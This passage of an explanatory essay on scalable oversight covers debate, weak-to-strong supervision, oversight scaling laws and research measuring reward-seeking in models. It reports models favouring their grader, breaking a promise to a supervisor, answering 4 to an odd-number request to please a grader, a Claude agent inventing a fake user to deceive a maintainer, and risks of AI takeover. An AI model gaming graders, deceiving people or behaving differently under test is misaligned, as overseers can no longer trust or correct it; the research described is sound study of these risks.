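By the same arithmetic, an honest argument with 100 fragile steps would also fail. The theorem therefore assumes stability, which roughly means that true claims have supporting arguments whose conclusions still hold if the probabilities of their parts change slightly. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. The result also assumes that people judge the smallest questions correctly and that training finds good strategies. Stability is plausible for a historical claim with several independent sources, but less so for a long proof,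 where one false step invalidates the whole proof, or for an argument that a new kind of AI system is safe, which may depend on a few uncertain assumptions. The paper is theoretical, so it can't show how often real questions meet this condition.

### As the judge falls behind

These experiments mostly compare one judge with one model. It is harder to work out how oversight changes as the gap in ability between model and judge grows. OpenAI studied this by having a small model supervise a large one. The small model learned from true labels and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. OpenAI trained the large model on those labels and measured how much better it performed than the small one.

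On a range of language tasks, the large model surpassed its weaker teacher, even when the two differed in size by four orders of magnitude. But on the task closest to oversight, predicting which answers people would prefer, the large model hardly improved on its teacher, however large it was. Leike takes this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not scale, because people will eventually be the weaker teacher. He adds that the argument is an analogy, since people differ from small models. The result dates from December 2023, and later models may generalise better.

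In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave each a chess-style rating. They estimated how often the overseer would win if the system were rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in eleven games.

| Contest | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
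|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden weakness in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the systems became stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, which supports using it, but an overseer that fails almost half the time is a weak safeguard. The researchers also studied chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one, much as Leike's automated researcher would help to align its successor. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but the chain needs more of them. If ten independent steps each succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 35 per cent of the time.

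### Will models do good work or please the grader?

Researchers who are optimistic about these methods expect judging work to remain easier than producing it, or expect good conduct on work people can check to carry over to work they can't. Leike adds that getting a model to use all its ability would help against deception. If detecting misconduct is easier than hiding it, he argues, a monitor using all its ability should catch an agent of similar size, and an agent that puts all its ability into its task has none left for plotting. If the optimists are right, assisted judges should keep up as models improve, and a model that behaves well in tests should behave much the same elsewhere.

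Others expect training to teach models to please whoever or whatever scores them. A model that learned this would also do well on tests, so a low cheating rate can't rule this out. But its behavior should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested that prediction directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leaders prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the style it had learned graders reward 80 per cent of the time, and the second copy used that same style 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero.

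They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while the model's preference between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then do a task that needed the tool. Whether it kept the promise depended on if it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a late version of a model answered 4 after seeing a stray note implying that the grader wanted even numbers.

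To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model prioritize satisfying its grader over serving the people it works for. However, it comes from unreleased versions, and safety training might have reduced the effect or merely taught the model that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that these two outcomes would look the same while a grader is watching.

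Some evidence also supports the optimists. Whenever Claude Opus 5.5 saw a faulty test alongside an accepted cheat, it reported the test, although it could have passed by copying the cheat. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are compatible, because models' good conduct today may depend on people being able to judge most of their work.

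The most important cases can't be tried out safely. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) separates safe inputs from dangerous ones, where an AI could succeed if it went rogue. His plan starts with getting AIs to follow instructions reliably on safe inputs, but it remains unclear whether the same motives will hold on dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, thinks aligning superintelligence is beyond present institutions. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the prover-estimator protocol, signalled strong disagreement in a public debate in August 2026 (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

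Christiano, who also helped to invent RLHF, is now much closer to the pessimists on the near future. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but still thought the risk was exceptionally high.

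The worry about graders is central to his warning. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his argument that training gives models an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was a British safety test in which a software maintainer resisted a Claude agent's request and the agent invented a fake user to support it. The agent clearly deceived someone who stood in its way, but the example doesn't show whether training on scores was the cause. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he also said that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues' results support that part of his argument better than the fake user does.

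According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during a period of very rapid progress. That solution would itself be alignment research, and people would have to judge it while the systems producing it were improving faster than ever.
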